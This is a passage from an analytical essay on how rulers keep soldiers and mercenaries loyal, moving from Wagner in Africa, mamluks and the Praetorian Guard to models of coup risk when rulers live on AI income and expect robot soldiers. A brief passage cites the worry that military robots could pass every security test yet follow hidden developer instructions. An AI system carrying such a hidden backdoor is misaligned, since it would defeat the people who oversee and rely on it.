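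Paying in minerals suits Touadéra because he has little cash, but the price seems high. i24NEWS's *Remaining Wagner Group mercenaries build opioid-fueled criminal empire in Central African Republic* puts Wagner's income from illicit gold exports at about $180 million a year and its strength at up to 500 members. That is about $360,000 for each of 500 members, though much of it presumably covers the running of the mines or goes to whoever controls the companies. These estimates are very uncertain, since the same article values the yearly output of the country's largest mine, which Wagner-linked interests control, at up to $500 million, far more than the export income.

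A ruler can stop paying wages to guards who misbehave, but he cannot easily take back a mine he has given them as payment, because they are armed and guard it. In the Central African Republic, Wagner already receives part of the country's resource income without having to seize power, so it has less reason to attempt a coup, but President Touadéra has also lost much of his ability to punish it. A ruler who let his guards run his data centres and keep the income would also find it hard to punish them.

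After Prigozhin's death, the Russian Defence Ministry took over most of Wagner's African operations and created the Africa Corps to run them. In August 2025 the ministry asked Touadéra to replace Wagner with the Africa Corps and to pay in cash. His government was reluctant because it thought Wagner more effective and preferred to pay in minerals. RMF24's *800 tys. dolarów tygodniowo za ochronę* cites an estimate that the new force would cost at least $800,000 a week, or about $42 million a year. The government had been spending about $650,000 a week on its mercenaries and on troops from Rwanda.

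By late 2026 both forces were in the country. A minister close to Touadéra told Clery and Beloumou Olomo that Wagner's men generally guided the newcomers because they knew the terrain. Anicet-Georges Dologuélé, a former prime minister now in opposition, thought the president had taken a significant risk by resisting Putin.

Sergey Eledinov, a security analyst based in Senegal, doubts that Moscow fully controls the Russians in the Central African Republic. He argues in allAfrica's *How Russia Lost the Ability to Leave the Central African Republic* (2026) that the force pays for itself through mining and has local connections that no longer depend on its original sponsor. Direct rule from Moscow would break up the arrangements that bring in its money. President Touadéra cannot remove the Russians without losing his protection and much of his income, so he has looked for additional foreign partners,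 though Eledinov expects each of them to want access to resources too.

If Eledinov is right, Touadéra depends on an armed business network that neither he nor Putin can easily dismiss. But the network still needs weapons and aircraft, and probably Moscow's tolerance. After Prigozhin mutinied in 2023, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced that Wagner would keep working in the Central African Republic and Mali.

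### Mali's dependence on Moscow

Moscow has had much more control in Mali. Wagner arrived there in late 2021 to support the military rulers who had taken power in coups in 2020 and 2021. In June 2025, Wagner handed its operations to the Africa Corps. According to MyJoyOnline's *Russian fighters confirm withdrawal from northern Mali city after separatist attacks*, most of the corps' fighters had served in Wagner. They reportedly earn at least $3,000 a month. But a Russian deputy defence minister now oversees them, and a general from Russian military intelligence runs their operations.

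Russian fighters in Mali have taken serious risks for their pay. According to allAfrica's *Mali Remains Strategic for Russia Despite Heavy Losses, Investigator Says* (2026), leaked Russian death records list 349 of them killed there between September 2023 and September 2026. Seventy of them died in one ambush near the Algerian border in July 2024. Lou Osbourn, who investigates Russian deployments, puts the losses at more than 10 per cent of the force. Machiavelli's claim that nobody will die for a wage looks wrong here, at least when the wage is good and the soldiers can hope to survive.

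On 25 April 2026, fighters linked to al-Qaeda and Tuareg separatists attacked cities across Mali, and a suicide bomber killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara, who had brokered the country's partnership with Russia. The Russians in the northern town of Kidal, who were close to being encircled, negotiated their own safe passage with the attackers and left (Princewill, 2026, *Rebels jeered Putin's troops out of a key African town*).

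The Africa Corps said that it had decided on the withdrawal jointly with Mali and that Malian troops had left with it. Nina Wilén, a specialist on African security, said in Mint's *Russia Bet Backfires for Mali as Rebels Retake Key Desert Town* that the Russians had left their Malian partners behind. Antena 3's *Mercenarii trimişi de Putin să lupte în Mali au fost alungaţi* reports that within ten days the Russians had also left Tessalit, begun to abandon Aguelhok, and concentrated around the capital, Bamako, and the routes used for gold mining.

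The Russians did not turn on Mali's government and kept fighting for it. According to Reuters' *Russia's Africa Corps Deploys New Drone in Mali as Strikes Increase* (2026), about 2,500 were still in the country in November 2026, and air and drone strikes had more than doubled since April. In October they helped the Malian army retake Kidal. But their commanders have to consider Russian losses and Russia's interests, and those interests may differ from the Malian government's.

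Mali's rulers would also find the Russians hard to replace, because they had expelled French troops and UN peacekeepers before the crisis. allAfrica's *What Russia’s Africa Corps Is Actually Doing in Mali* (2026) reports that fuel for Bamako now moves only under armed Russian escort, in return for mining concessions and gold-refining deals. If Moscow asked for a larger share of the gold or a say in government appointments, Mali could hardly refuse. A patron state in this position can gain a great deal of influence over a ruler without threatening a coup.

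### How Egypt's slave soldiers took power

Medieval Muslim rulers tried to prevent divided loyalty by buying soldiers as boys. *Slave Soldiers and Islam* (Pipes, 1981) describes the usual career of such a soldier, or mamluk. Traders brought him from outside the Muslim world when he was old enough to train but still young enough to mould. He converted to Islam, trained for five to eight years, and then joined the ruler's army, where he could rise to high command. In Egypt he normally gained his freedom after training and received pay or income from land, so his later service resembled that of a well-paid foreign professional.

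Rulers valued mamluks because they had no local family and owed everything to the man who had bought them. An eleventh-century handbook on government, which Pipes quotes, includes a verse that begins, "One obedient slave is better than three hundred sons".

Al-Salih Ayyub became sultan of Egypt in 1240. The year before, most of his troops had deserted him during a struggle for power, but his mamluks (slave soldiers) stayed. As sultan he bought many more and housed a regiment of them on an island in the Nile. They remained loyal to him until he died in November 1249, during an invasion by King Louis IX of France.

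His son Turanshah arrived the following February to take the throne. The mamluks played a leading part in defeating the French, but Turanshah gave important posts to followers he had brought with him and threatened the older officers. In May 1250 a group of mamluks murdered him. They put his father's widow, Shajar al-Durr, on the throne. A mamluk commander, Aybak, then married her and became sultan, and mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottoman conquest of 1517.

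The mamluks had been loyal to the man who bought and promoted them, and his son Turanshah could not inherit that loyalty. Turanshah needed supporters of his own, but promoting them threatened the soldiers who already controlled the palace. Later sultans often had the same problem, because each bought and favoured new mamluks while the men his predecessor had bought feared losing their positions. A ruler who relies on personal loyalty may therefore be safe himself but leave his heir in danger.

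Mamluks could not pass their status on to their sons, and Blaydes argues that this led individual mamluks to prey on the state's resources. Farmland moved out of government control, much of it into religious endowments. She calls the result a "self-undermining equilibrium" because the rule that kept the military elite from becoming hereditary also gave its members a reason to weaken the state that paid them.

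### Did slave soldiers shorten reigns?

*The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) compares how long rulers stayed in power in Western Europe and the Islamic world before 1500. Reigns were of similar length in the eighth century. After that, Christian kings lasted longer and longer compared with Muslim sultans, partly because the kings became less likely to be overthrown by force.

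This risk can greatly affect how long a ruler stays in power. A hypothetical king with a 4 per cent chance of dying naturally each year and a 6 per cent chance of being overthrown would reign for ten years on average. If the chance of overthrow fell to 1 per cent, the average would double to twenty.

Blaydes and Chaney attribute the divergence to how rulers raised their armies. European kings relied on landed nobles, who could resist a king who abused them. That threat forced kings to bargain, and the limits they accepted made their rule more stable. A sultan with an army of imported slaves needed local notables less, so they had less power to bargain for limits on his rule, but he was more likely to lose the throne.

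The economist Chris Blattman thinks the most important part of the argument is a footnote about why Muslim rulers could afford to hire foreign armies after the fall of Rome and European kings could not. Muslim rulers had taken over capable tax systems from the Byzantine and Sassanid empires, so they could pay for these armies without bargaining with their own elites. On this view, wealth made sultans less secure by letting them buy an army without local ties. A ruler with AI-generated wealth could also choose to buy such an army.

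One reason to doubt that mamluks caused the shorter reigns is that rulers may have turned to them because they were already in danger. Pipes finds that new dynasties seldom relied on slave soldiers, who usually appeared two or three generations later, when a ruler wanted to replace troops he no longer trusted, as al-Salih Ayyub did. If unstable dynasties bought more mamluks, their rulers would have had shorter reigns even if the mamluks protected them.

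Rules of succession also differed. In much of Western Europe the eldest son came to inherit the throne, so everyone knew who the next king would be, and he was often young. Muslim dynasties more often left brothers, uncles and sons to compete for power. The political scientists Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell found that European kings between 1000 and 1800 were less likely to lose their thrones where the eldest son inherited. Succession rules could therefore explain part of the gap, particularly since a king who inherits young has more years to rule.

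The European half of the comparison is also uncertain. Historians disagree about whether feudalism was a single system. Broadstreet's *Feudalism as a contested concept* discusses this disagreement in connection with the study. If nobles' relations with their kings varied widely, it is harder to credit one set of institutions with longer reigns across the region.

The murder of Turanshah is better evidence that mamluks could be dangerous than the difference in average reigns, because we can see what threatened the mamluks and how they responded. However, one case doesn't show how often mamluks turned on their rulers. The comparison of reigns covers many more rulers, but we can't use it to separate the effect of the soldiers from the effects of other differences between the two regions.

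### Selling the throne

Soldiers can profit from removing a ruler without governing themselves. The Praetorian Guard protected Rome's emperors and received large bonuses when a new one took office. In March 193 some of its soldiers murdered the emperor Pertinax, who had ruled for less than three months and had tried to restore discipline. Two rich senators then bid for the guards' support at their camp.

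The historian Cassius Dio, a senator at the time, wrote that Sulpicianus had offered 20,000 sesterces per soldier when Didius Julianus raised the bid to 25,000. Julianus also warned the guards that his rival was Pertinax's father-in-law and might avenge him. They chose Julianus, whose offer was worth about six years of a guard's ordinary pay by a common estimate.

Guards who receive a bonus whenever a new emperor takes power have a reason to want emperors replaced more often. Raising their salaries might make them more cautious, but the bonus would still tempt them if they expected to keep their jobs under the next emperor.

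Julianus ruled for 66 days. He had gained the throne by buying the support of the guards nearest the palace, but they did not protect him when Septimius Severus marched on Rome with a larger army from the Danube. Severus dismissed the guards and formed a new guard from his own soldiers.

### Replacing the sultan of Oman

In 1970 British officers in Oman helped remove the ruler they served, Sultan Said bin Taimur, though none of them could have taken his place. The sultan's armed forces had a British commander and many other British officers, some lent by Britain and others working for the sultan under contract. Many of the ordinary soldiers were Baloch.

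Oman had exported oil since 1967, but Said spent little of the income on his people, and rebels controlled much of the southern province of Dhofar. British officials feared that he would lose the war. On 23 July 1970 a small party entered his palace in Salalah to demand that he abdicate in favour of his son Qaboos, and troops under British command surrounded the building. Said was wounded in the struggle and signed the abdication. The Royal Air Force flew him out, and he spent the rest of his life in London.

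British officials had known of the plan in advance and approved it. The officers on loan still depended on the British army for their careers and pensions. This is close to Machiavelli's warning about auxiliaries, but these officers backed a member of the ruling family rather than conquering the country for Britain or for themselves. The person they backed was more likely to win the war and would keep employing them.

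Foreign officers ended one sultan's reign and helped to secure that of his successor, Qaboos. Qaboos spent far more on development and the army, and with British, Iranian and Jordanian help he had largely defeated the rebels by the end of 1975. He kept British officers in senior posts for years and ruled until he died in 2020.

### Hired forces that stayed loyal

Betrayals are easier to remember than uneventful service, which makes hired forces look more treacherous than they are. If 100 hired forces each served for fifty years and ten of them rebelled once, historians would have ten dramatic stories, but there would be only one rebellion for every 500 years of service. Nobody has made a complete count of real hired forces, so we do not know the actual rate.

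A count of hired forces would include many loyal ones. The foreign soldiers of the Gulf monarchies and Brunei's Gurkhas have served for decades without overthrowing a ruler on their own behalf. Pipes deliberately leaves out the slave soldiers who became rulers, and concludes that many of the others served competently and faithfully for long periods when their masters used them judiciously.

When the army of Emperor Charles V attacked Rome in May 1527, 147 of the pope's 189 Swiss Guards died defending Clement VII, and the rest helped him reach safety. Many of the attackers were also mercenaries, but they had gone unpaid for months, had stopped obeying their commanders and wanted to plunder the city. Rulers who fail to pay hired soldiers risk losing control of them, though regular pay does not fully explain the difference between the two forces.

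In August 1792, other Swiss Guards defended the Tuileries palace in Paris against a revolutionary crowd, although King Louis XVI had already left. About 600 of them died, many after the king had ordered them to stop firing. The Swiss regiments in France served under agreements with their home cantons, which earned money by supplying soldiers and wanted to protect their reputation. A guard who deserted could therefore harm others at home, as could one of Brunei's Gurkhas.

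The English mercenary John Hawkwood changed employers several times, then served Florence for most of his last years and died there in 1394. Machiavelli wrote that nobody could know whether Hawkwood was loyal because he had never won a decisive victory, and that Florence would have been at his mercy if he had won one. He had a point, but if every captain's loyalty is explained by a lack of opportunity, no evidence could count against the argument.

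Machiavelli preferred citizen militias to mercenaries, but the militia he helped create also did badly. It broke and ran when Spanish troops attacked the town of Prato in 1512. The Florentine republic fell within weeks, and Machiavelli lost his job.

Some of the most loyal hired forces were too small to be much of a threat to their employers. The pope's 189 Swiss guards could die defending him, but there were too few of them to govern Rome without him. A ruler who wants hired soldiers to control a whole country would have to trust their commanders with far more power than the Swiss had.

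## How would AI change the bargain between a ruler and paid enforcers?

AI could make soldiers much cheaper to keep loyal than they are in an oil state, because a data centre might lose most of its income if mutineers captured it. But AI could also make soldiers' loyalty far more expensive if they expect robots to replace them. They would put little value on a high salary that may soon end, and they would still have their weapons in the meantime.

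Acemoglu and colleagues do not discuss AI, so the calculations below extend the simplified loyalty wage and are not results from their paper. The calculations start from the basic example, which has rents of $500 billion a year, 200,000 soldiers, a 30 per cent chance that a coup succeeds, an outside option of $20,000 and a discount factor of 0.95.

### How much of the income could mutineers keep?

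In the basic example, soldiers who seize power collect all of the ruler's rents. That is close to the truth for oil. The officers who overthrew Libya's king in 1969 kept exporting, and within about a year they had pressed foreign companies to pay more. The seizable share, s, is the fraction of the rents that mutineers could go on collecting. Loyalty then requires:

w ≥ β[γsR/x + (1 − γ)a]

If mutineers could seize only a tenth of the rents, each would receive $250,000 a year from a successful mutiny instead of $2.5 million. The loyalty wage would fall from $726,000 to about $85,000, and the total bill would fall from $145 billion to $17 billion, or 3.4 per cent of rents.

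No army has yet overthrown a ruler who lived on AI income, so we can only estimate the share of that income soldiers could capture from how AI businesses work. Soldiers could occupy a data centre in an hour, and the computers would keep running as long as they had power and cooling. But the operators control them with passwords and cryptographic keys. Without the keys, the soldiers might have to erase the machines and install new software, and they would lose the AI model unless they had a copy.

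An AI model is easier to take than an oil field. Carvalho points out that a model is just a large table of numbers, so a thief could copy it without invading anything. Plotters with a friend inside the company could copy it before the coup, and a fleeing ruler could take a copy abroad and delete the original. If several groups ended up with the same model, they would compete for customers and each would earn less.

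Mutineers would also need engineers. They could force the engineers to stay, but few officers could tell if an engineer was causing faults instead of fixing them. Similarly, Carvalho expects that customers whom an AI company dislikes would struggle to prove that the company had handicapped their AI systems.

Foreign governments could do more damage. The Gulf's data centres already depend on American permission to buy chips. An embargo would reduce income slowly, because installed chips would keep working for years, but foreign customers could switch to another supplier within weeks. American AI companies could also cut off a whole country, as Carvalho warns. If mutineers sold services that relied on an American model, the American government could end most of their sales with one order.

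Income from foreign shares may be the hardest to seize. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they gained control of Afghanistan's central bank, but the United States froze about $7 billion of the bank's reserves held in America. Similarly, guards who overthrew a ruler with stakes in American AI companies could fail to get his dividends. Taxes on AI use at home are easier to seize, since local businesses would probably pay whoever controlled the tax office.

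These obstacles might not protect a ruler from people close to him. A prince who sits on the AI company's board may already know the engineers, the customers and the officials in Washington. If he led the coup, he might be able to seize nearly all of the AI wealth. A foreign government might even prefer him to the ruler, as Britain preferred Sultan Said's son in Oman. So even if the ruler paid his sergeants $85,000 each, he could still need a fortune to satisfy a few relatives and executives.

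The ruler would also depend on whoever could cut off the mutineers' income. If Washington can stop 90 per cent of that income after a coup, it can also do so before one. The ruler would save $128 billion a year in wages, but his patron state could ask for a good deal in return.

The formula also leaves out sabotage. Soldiers guarding a data centre may be unable to run it, but they could destroy its cooling system with a few grenades. A ruler who would lose billions of dollars in an attack has reason to grant their demands, even if they could never collect the money. He could reduce this danger by spreading the computers across several sites or countries, though each site would need its own guards.

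### What if soldiers expect robots to replace them?

So far, a loyal soldier expects to keep his salary for life. Suppose instead that each year there is a chance, p, that robots take his job and he has to live on his outside option from then on. The value of staying loyal, V, is this year's wage plus the discounted value of next year's two possibilities:

V = w + β[(1 − p)V + pa/(1 − β)]

Collecting the terms in V gives:

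V = [w + βpa/(1 − β)] / [1 − β(1 − p)]

A coup is worth the same as before, β[γsR/x + (1 − γ)a]/(1 − β), if we assume that successful mutineers keep their rents permanently. Write w₀ for the loyalty wage without any risk of replacement. A soldier then does better by staying loyal only if:

w ≥ w₀ + [βp/(1 − β)](w₀ − a)

The second term compensates the soldier for the well-paid years he may lose. With a 20 per cent chance of replacement each year, βp/(1 − β) is 3.8. If all the rents are seizable, w₀ is $726,000, which is $706,000 more than the soldier could earn elsewhere. Adding 3.8 times that difference raises the loyalty wage to about $3.4 million. The ruler can't afford this because he has only $2.5 million of rents per soldier.

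| Yearly chance of replacement | Wage if all rents are seizable | Share of rents | Wage if a tenth is seizable | Share of rents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $726,000 | 29% | $85,000 | 3.4% |
| 5% | $1.4 million | 56% | $146,000 | 5.8% |
| 10% | $2.1 million | 83% | $207,000 | 8.3% |
| 20% | $3.4 million | 136% | $330,000 | 13% |
| 50% | $7.4 million | 297% | $698,000 | 28% |

If all the rents can be seized, the ruler runs out of money once the yearly chance passes about 13 per cent, but he can afford even a 50 per cent chance if only a tenth can be seized. A ruler whose AI income would mostly disappear after a coup is therefore much safer while he waits for robots.

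Soldiers would act on when they expect robots to arrive. If they are wrong, they could attempt a coup over robots that never come. A ruler might try to hide his plans, but large orders for armed robots are hard to conceal from the officers who would train alongside them.

The soldiers' fear of being replaced is reasonable because robots could save the ruler money. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot currently costs about $18 an hour to own and run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. A robot working day and night would cost about $158,000 a year at $18 an hour, and under $9,000 at $1. Today's robots cannot do a soldier's job, and armed ones would cost more. But a ruler paying $726,000 per soldier would have a strong reason to replace them as soon as he could, whereas one paying $85,000 could wait for cheaper machines.

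### Would mutineers keep their share?

The $3.4 million wage depends heavily on the assumption that successful mutineers never lose their rents. But their leader would face the same temptation as the ruler to replace his supporters with AI. Forethought argues that the leader of a coup could later do this to everyone who had helped him, including his closest allies.

If every successful mutineer also faces a 20 per cent chance each year of being pushed out and left with only $20,000 a year, the coup loses most of its value. The loyalty wage then falls back to about $722,000, almost the same as with no robots, because the risk reduces the value of the job and the coup in nearly the same proportion.

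The danger to a ruler therefore comes mainly from people who expect to control the robots after a coup. A general might expect to, but a private probably would not. To recruit the private, the general would have to persuade him that he would still be paid once the robots arrived, which is the same promise the ruler could not make believable. The prospect of being replaced by robots may thus tempt generals more to attempt a coup, while making it harder for them to find followers. If a coup needs only a few officers, however, they could agree to share control of the robots.

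The period before a replacement force is ready can be dangerous for a ruler, as two Ottoman sultans found. Selim III built a new army on European lines, and in 1807 auxiliary troops and the Janissaries, the old infantry corps, deposed him. His cousin Mahmud II spent years winning over the artillery and promoting Janissary officers he trusted before he announced a new force in 1826. When the Janissaries mutinied, his artillery shelled their barracks and his men killed thousands of them. The Janissaries had other grievances, but both revolts began when they saw a replacement coming. Mahmud survived because he already had another force that could beat them.

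A ruler with robots might still worry about whom they obeyed. *Algorithmic A-Legality*, a 2025 paper, argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long term because strong states rely on virtues such as loyalty, sacrifice and honour, which machines can only simulate. Even a ruler who cares only about obedience would need to know that the robots would keep following his orders in a coup, and he would have to trust the people who built them. Forethought warns that military robots could pass every security test and still act on hidden instructions from their developers.

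### Could pensions or advance payments help?

If soldiers believed they would keep receiving their full wage as a pension after robots replaced them, the chance of replacement would no longer affect the loyalty wage, which would return to $726,000, or $85,000 if a tenth of rents were seizable. The ruler would then have to pay for both the robots and the pensions. But once the robots could defeat the retired soldiers, he would no longer need to keep paying them.

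After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, Japan's new government built an army of conscripts. The samurai had hereditary stipends, which were something like a pension, and in 1876 the government forced them to exchange these for bonds that paid most of them much less. The next year, rebels from Satsuma in the south-west fought the new army for months and lost. Most samurai did not join them, and those who did had political grievances as well, but they rebelled only after the government had an army to use against them. Carvalho uses the samurai as an example of skilled fighters who lost their place in society when peasants with modern rifles and artillery could beat them.

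The ruler could instead pay soldiers before replacing them. Suppose they know that robots will take their jobs next year. If all rents are seizable, each soldier needs about $14.1 million this year to stay loyal, the same as in the earlier example of a new democracy that will soon disband its army. If a tenth is seizable, each needs about $1.3 million, for a total of $262 billion, or just over half of one year's rents. A large severance payment may therefore work when soldiers could seize only a small share of the rents.

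The payment is hard to time. Soldiers who expect the ruler to cheat them later will put little value on wealth he can take back, such as houses and land inside the country, which a ruler with robots could confiscate. Wealth he can't take back, such as gold in a soldier's cellar, gives them security, but then he can't punish them for attempting a coup by taking it away.

A trustee outside the country could avoid both problems. A foreign bank might hold $1.3 million for each soldier and pay it to him if he lost his job, unless the army had attempted a coup. The ruler could not take the money back, and the soldiers could not collect it by rebelling. But the bank would have to decide what counted as a coup, perhaps while each side accused the other of starting one. The bank's government could also freeze the fund, so the ruler and the soldiers would both have to trust a foreign state.

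Shares in the AI company might also help if soldiers held them abroad. A soldier with shares would gain from the company's growth even after losing his job, and he would have less reason to damage its data centres. The ruler could still move profits into another company or issue more shares to himself, as controlling owners sometimes do at small investors' expense.

A ruler's promise to keep paying soldiers may be most believable if it leaves them with some power. The ruler could require human officers to authorise every use of armed robots, or let the army keep weapons that could defeat the robots. Soldiers would then have good reason to expect continued pay. But the ruler would still need their consent, so he would give up much of what he wanted from the robots.

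### Unemployment and public incomes

If AI took many civilian jobs, soldiers would have fewer other jobs to choose from. This would barely affect the loyalty wage if mutineers could seize all the rents, as with the foreign recruits discussed earlier. The effect would be somewhat larger if they could seize less. If they could seize only a tenth of the rents, a fall in what soldiers could earn elsewhere from $20,000 to $3,000 would lower the loyalty wage from $85,000 to $73,000.

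Unemployment would do more to keep enforcers from refusing orders. An enforcer who needs an extra $50,000 to carry out orders he dislikes would obey for $53,000 instead of $70,000. His parents and cousins might also rely on his salary if they had lost their own jobs, making it harder for him to quit. But those relatives might be in the crowd he was facing. *Algorithmic A-Legality* predicts that authoritarian rulers will face more redundant and disaffected citizens, as well as AI that they cannot fully control. A ruler could therefore pay each soldier less but need more of them.

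A generous public income would have the opposite effect. If everyone could live on $100,000 a year without working, the same enforcer would need $150,000 in total to obey. If a tenth of the rents could be seized in a coup, the income needed to prevent one would rise to about $138,000. Soldiers who also received the public income would need only the difference as pay. The ruler would have to be very rich to offer this, since even $20,000 a year for each of 50 million people would cost $1 trillion, twice the rents in the example.

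The ruler could also stop the public income of anyone who disobeyed. A deserter would then be as poor as if the programme did not exist, while obedient citizens would have a comfortable life to lose. The income could therefore become another means of control if he decided who received it. It protects potential deserters only if courts, or officials outside his control, can make him keep paying it.

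### Does money still buy loyalty when everyone is rich?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper on the consequences of rapid AI progress, suggests that AI could produce enough to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy. If people already had such a life, extra pay might not persuade them to shoot at their neighbours.

We can estimate this with the square-root measure of income used earlier. An enforcer with $20,000 a year demands another $50,000 to carry out an order he dislikes. If he had $100,000 a year without the job, he would demand another $93,000 for the same order, and if he had $1 million, about $261,000. The amount rises because each extra dollar is worth less to him as he gets richer, even though he objects to the order no more strongly.

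A ruler with enough money could still afford this. Paying 200,000 people an extra $261,000 each would cost $52 billion a year, about 10 per cent of rents of $500 billion and 1 per cent of rents of $5 trillion. But if soldiers stopped caring about extra money altogether, no amount would be enough, though they would also lose interest in a coup for profit. The remaining plotters would be people who wanted power, hated the ruler or feared what he might do to them, and higher pay would satisfy few of them.

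Some things would stay scarce even if factories could make nearly everything. Only so many people can live beside the sea in the capital or hold a high office. A ruler might offer enforcers land, rank, citizenship or early access to a medical treatment. Machines can't create more top positions in a hierarchy, so a general who already had everything he could buy might still care a great deal about who commanded whom. The ruler's own position would be the most desirable of these scarce goods, which would put him at risk.

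### Watching the officers

AI surveillance could make coups less likely to succeed. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make surveillance much broader and more accurate, and a ruler could use it to watch his own forces. Plotters have to contact one another, move troops and obtain ammunition. Software could look for signs of this by comparing phone records, vehicle movements and weapons stores across an entire army, much faster than human analysts could.

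If this reduced the chance of a successful coup from 30 to 10 per cent, it would have as large an effect as the successful counterbalancing discussed earlier. The ruler could then afford to pay guards while waiting for robots. With a 20 per cent yearly chance of replacement, and if all rents could be seized, the loyalty wage would fall from $3.4 million to about $1.15 million. The wage bill would take 46 per cent of rents instead of more than 100 per cent.

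There is a lack of public evidence that AI has exposed a military plot. The clearest recent evidence on surveillance inside a security force comes from the United States, where officials have looked mainly for leaks and foreign spies. According to MeriTalk, the director of the Pentagon's insider-threat centre said in August 2025 that his agency was using AI to find risks among staff earlier, with a human still involved in decisions.

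The Pentagon has also tried to check loyalty more directly. In October 2025, The Spokesman-Review's *Pentagon plans widespread random polygraphs, NDAs to stanch leaks* described a draft plan for random polygraph tests of a headquarters staff of more than 5,000, potentially including four-star generals. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, thought the plan had more to do with loyalty to the leadership than with foreign espionage. In August 2026, investigators gave polygraph tests to about 50 officers and civilians on the Joint Staff over leaks about the Iran war, according to Hindustan Times' *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*.

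AI has not made such tests reliable. Military Times' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026) describes slides from a project that had worked since 2019 on software to detect deceptive speech. One slide from May 2025 shows a computer-generated interviewer questioning an applicant while language models assess the applicant's emotions. Officials say their current polygraph research does not use language models or analyze faces or voices, but they did not address other software for detecting deceptive speech. Military Times also reports that research suggests AI analysis of speech, voices or faces identifies a lie about half the time, no better than chance.

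Other methods have had little more success. Tests of an eye-movement system on American defence personnel gave mixed results, according to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization*, but the agency still commissioned its own version of the software. A basic difficulty is that nobody knows for certain who was lying in past interviews. The legal scholar Kyri Kotsoglou argues in Clubic's *Le Pentagone veut moderniser son polygraphe avec l’IA* that AI may find new patterns in the body's reactions, but that without this knowledge we cannot tell whether they indicate lies.

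Even a fairly accurate loyalty test would flag many loyal soldiers as plotters. Suppose 200 of the ruler's 200,000 soldiers are plotting, and a test correctly classifies 90 per cent of plotters and 90 per cent of loyal soldiers. It would flag 180 plotters and 19,980 loyal soldiers, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be plotting.

If the ruler dismissed everyone the test accused, loyal soldiers would face a 10 per cent yearly chance of losing their jobs, just as if robots were replacing them. If all rents could be seized, the loyalty wage would be about $700,000, almost no saving from the original $726,000, even if the tests had cut the chance of a successful coup to 10 per cent. The ruler would do better to investigate the accused and dismiss only those he found other evidence against.

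Even an unreliable test may frighten people into obedience. A former CIA officer argues in the Hindustan Times that a polygraph's power comes from making people confess. Plotters who believed AI could read their faces might give up or betray one another. But innocent officers might also stop talking to one another, which, like other measures against coups, could make the army worse at fighting.

### Who controls the surveillance?

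A unit that watches officers can itself become dangerous, as happened in South Korea. In October 1979, President Park Chung-hee's intelligence chief shot him dead. Chun Doo-hwan then used his position as head of the military's security command to seize power. The command was only two years old and combined the former security units of the army, navy and air force.

The command's successor gathered information on officers, which influenced promotions to general, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Military counterintelligence dissolving after 49 years* (2026). The successor also sent troops to the National Assembly and the election commission and organised teams to detain politicians when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024. The Korea Herald's *Defense Counterintelligence Command to be dissolved in reform drive* reports that the next government decided to divide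 its work among several organisations and cut its staff of 3,000 by about half. The government also planned to end its monitoring of political trends and its collection of personnel intelligence.

The replacement counterintelligence headquarters opened on 3 August 2026 (Bahk, 2026, *Defense ministry launches new counterintelligence headquarters*). An unnamed officer told The Korea Herald that putting several oversight bodies under the defence minister could create a new concentration of power. Korea JoongAng Daily had also called for safeguards to stop the successor bodies from becoming new centres of power.

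South Korea's surveillance unit relied on people, but AI could let a much smaller unit watch a whole army. If 100 analysts could see every officer's messages, their commander would know which generals were unhappy and which had secrets to hide. He could invent a plot to remove a rival, or hide a real plot from the ruler. If the ruler cut the army's chance of a successful coup to 10 per cent but gave this commander a 30 per cent chance of taking all the rents, he would have to pay the surveillance unit most of what he had previously paid his soldiers.

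The ruler could have several units watch one another, which would have the same advantages and problems as other forms of counterbalancing. If he ran the surveillance software himself, he would not need a commander to do it, but he would still need people to install, update and repair it. Political favourites who benefit from surveillance may also try to escape it. In spring 2025, after an adviser to the US defence secretary complained that he and his team might soon face polygraphs, the White House temporarily stopped the tests, according to The Spokesman-Review. A plotter with similar access could ask for the same exemption.

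### The balance as robots come nearer

The ruler benefits when enforcers could seize only a small share of the wealth, when civilian job prospects are poor and when surveillance is accurate. The prospect of being replaced by machines favours any enforcers who think they would control those machines after a coup, and secure public incomes make it easier for all enforcers to refuse him. These effects will change over time. Soldiers can foresee being replaced by robots before the robots can protect the ruler, so his position may weaken at first and improve later.

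The table gives hypothetical figures for four stages. It assumes that successful mutineers keep their rents and that the ruler still employs 200,000 soldiers.

| Stage | Chance that a coup succeeds | Yearly chance of replacement | Cost if all rents are seizable | Cost if a tenth is seizable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers don't expect robots | 30% | None | 29% of rents | 3.4% of rents |
| Soldiers expect robots soon | 30% | 20% | 136% of rents | 13% of rents |
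| Robots guard the palace | 5% | 50% | 50% of rents | 5% of rents |
| Robots could defeat most of the army | 1% | 50% | 10% of rents | 1.3% of rents |

The second stage is the most dangerous for the ruler. If all the rents are seizable, he can't pay soldiers enough to keep them loyal through it, and they have a strong reason to seize the rents before the third stage begins. He would want to keep the second stage as short as possible, perhaps by buying finished robots from abroad instead of building them slowly at home.

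The ruler would want his first robots where they would make a coup harder, around the palace, the data centres and the broadcasting stations, even if they would save more money on ordinary patrols. The cost of preventing a coup hardly depends on how many soldiers would share the rents, so replacing half the soldiers with robots would save little unless the robots also made a coup harder.

A ruler may also remove commanders before machines can do their jobs. On 24 January 2026, China's defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. The commission, which once had seven members, was left with only President Xi Jinping and one other. War on the Rocks' *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* interprets the purges and the army's growing use of AI as two responses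 to Xi's distrust of his commanders.

The army's official newspaper has nevertheless continued to say that humans will stay in command. War on the Rocks searched it for key phrases and found that the number of articles explicitly giving a human commander the final decision over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Xi's commission publishes the newspaper, so the articles aren't good evidence of what officers believe. They may be meant to reassure officers who fear for their jobs. The reasons for the investigations are also uncertain, so China is at most a suggestive example of a ruler preparing to depend less on his generals.

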